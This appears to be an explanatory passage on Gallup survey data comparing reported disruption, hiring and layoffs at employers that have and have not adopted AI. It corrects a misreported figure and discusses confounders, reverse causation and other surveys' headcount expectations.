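| Reported by employees | Organization has adopted AI | Organization has not adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
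| Disruptive change to a large or very large extent | 27% | 17% |
| Hiring and expanding | 34% | 28% |
| Letting people go and shrinking | 23% | 16% |
| Hiring and expanding, organizations of 10,000 or more | 30% | 36% |
| Letting people go and shrinking, organizations of 10,000 or more | 33% | 23% |

Tom's Hardware gives the disruption figure for organizations without AI as 12%, but the figure in Kemp's text is 17%. The mistake makes the gap look like 15 points instead of 10.

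Overall, reports of expansion exceeded reports of reductions by 11 points in organizations that had adopted AI and by 12 points in those that had not. Both kinds of report were more common in adopting organizations. But among organizations with 10,000 or more employees, reports of reductions exceeded reports of expansion by 3 points where the employer had adopted AI, while reports of expansion exceeded reports of reductions by 13 points where it had not.

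AI may not have caused any of these differences. Gallup asked employees about disruption but not what caused it, so an employee could have been thinking of a merger or a new chief executive. NBER notes that larger, more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use AI. Such firms may also reorganize more often regardless of AI. Comparing only very large employers removes much of the difference in size, but not differences in industry. For example, a technology company that had overhired and a hospital system short of nurses would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect on either.

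The order of events is also unclear. A company under pressure to cut costs may lay people off first and then buy AI to help those who remain. Employees whose department was just reorganized may also be more likely to have heard about the company's AI plans, so the disruption itself would put them in the adopting group.

AI could still account for part of the pattern at large employers. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected modest growth. This matches the direction of Gallup's figures, but the reduction is small, and more than 90% of executives in the four-country survey said AI had not affected employment so far. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce in the coming year. A year earlier, 32% had expected this, and about half that share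 went on to report a reduction.

Executives in the four-country survey expected about two thirds of the coming reduction in staff to result from hiring fewer people. Employees would notice this less than layoffs, and it might appear in Gallup's survey only as fewer reports of expansion. A hiring freeze caused by weak sales would look the same in that survey.
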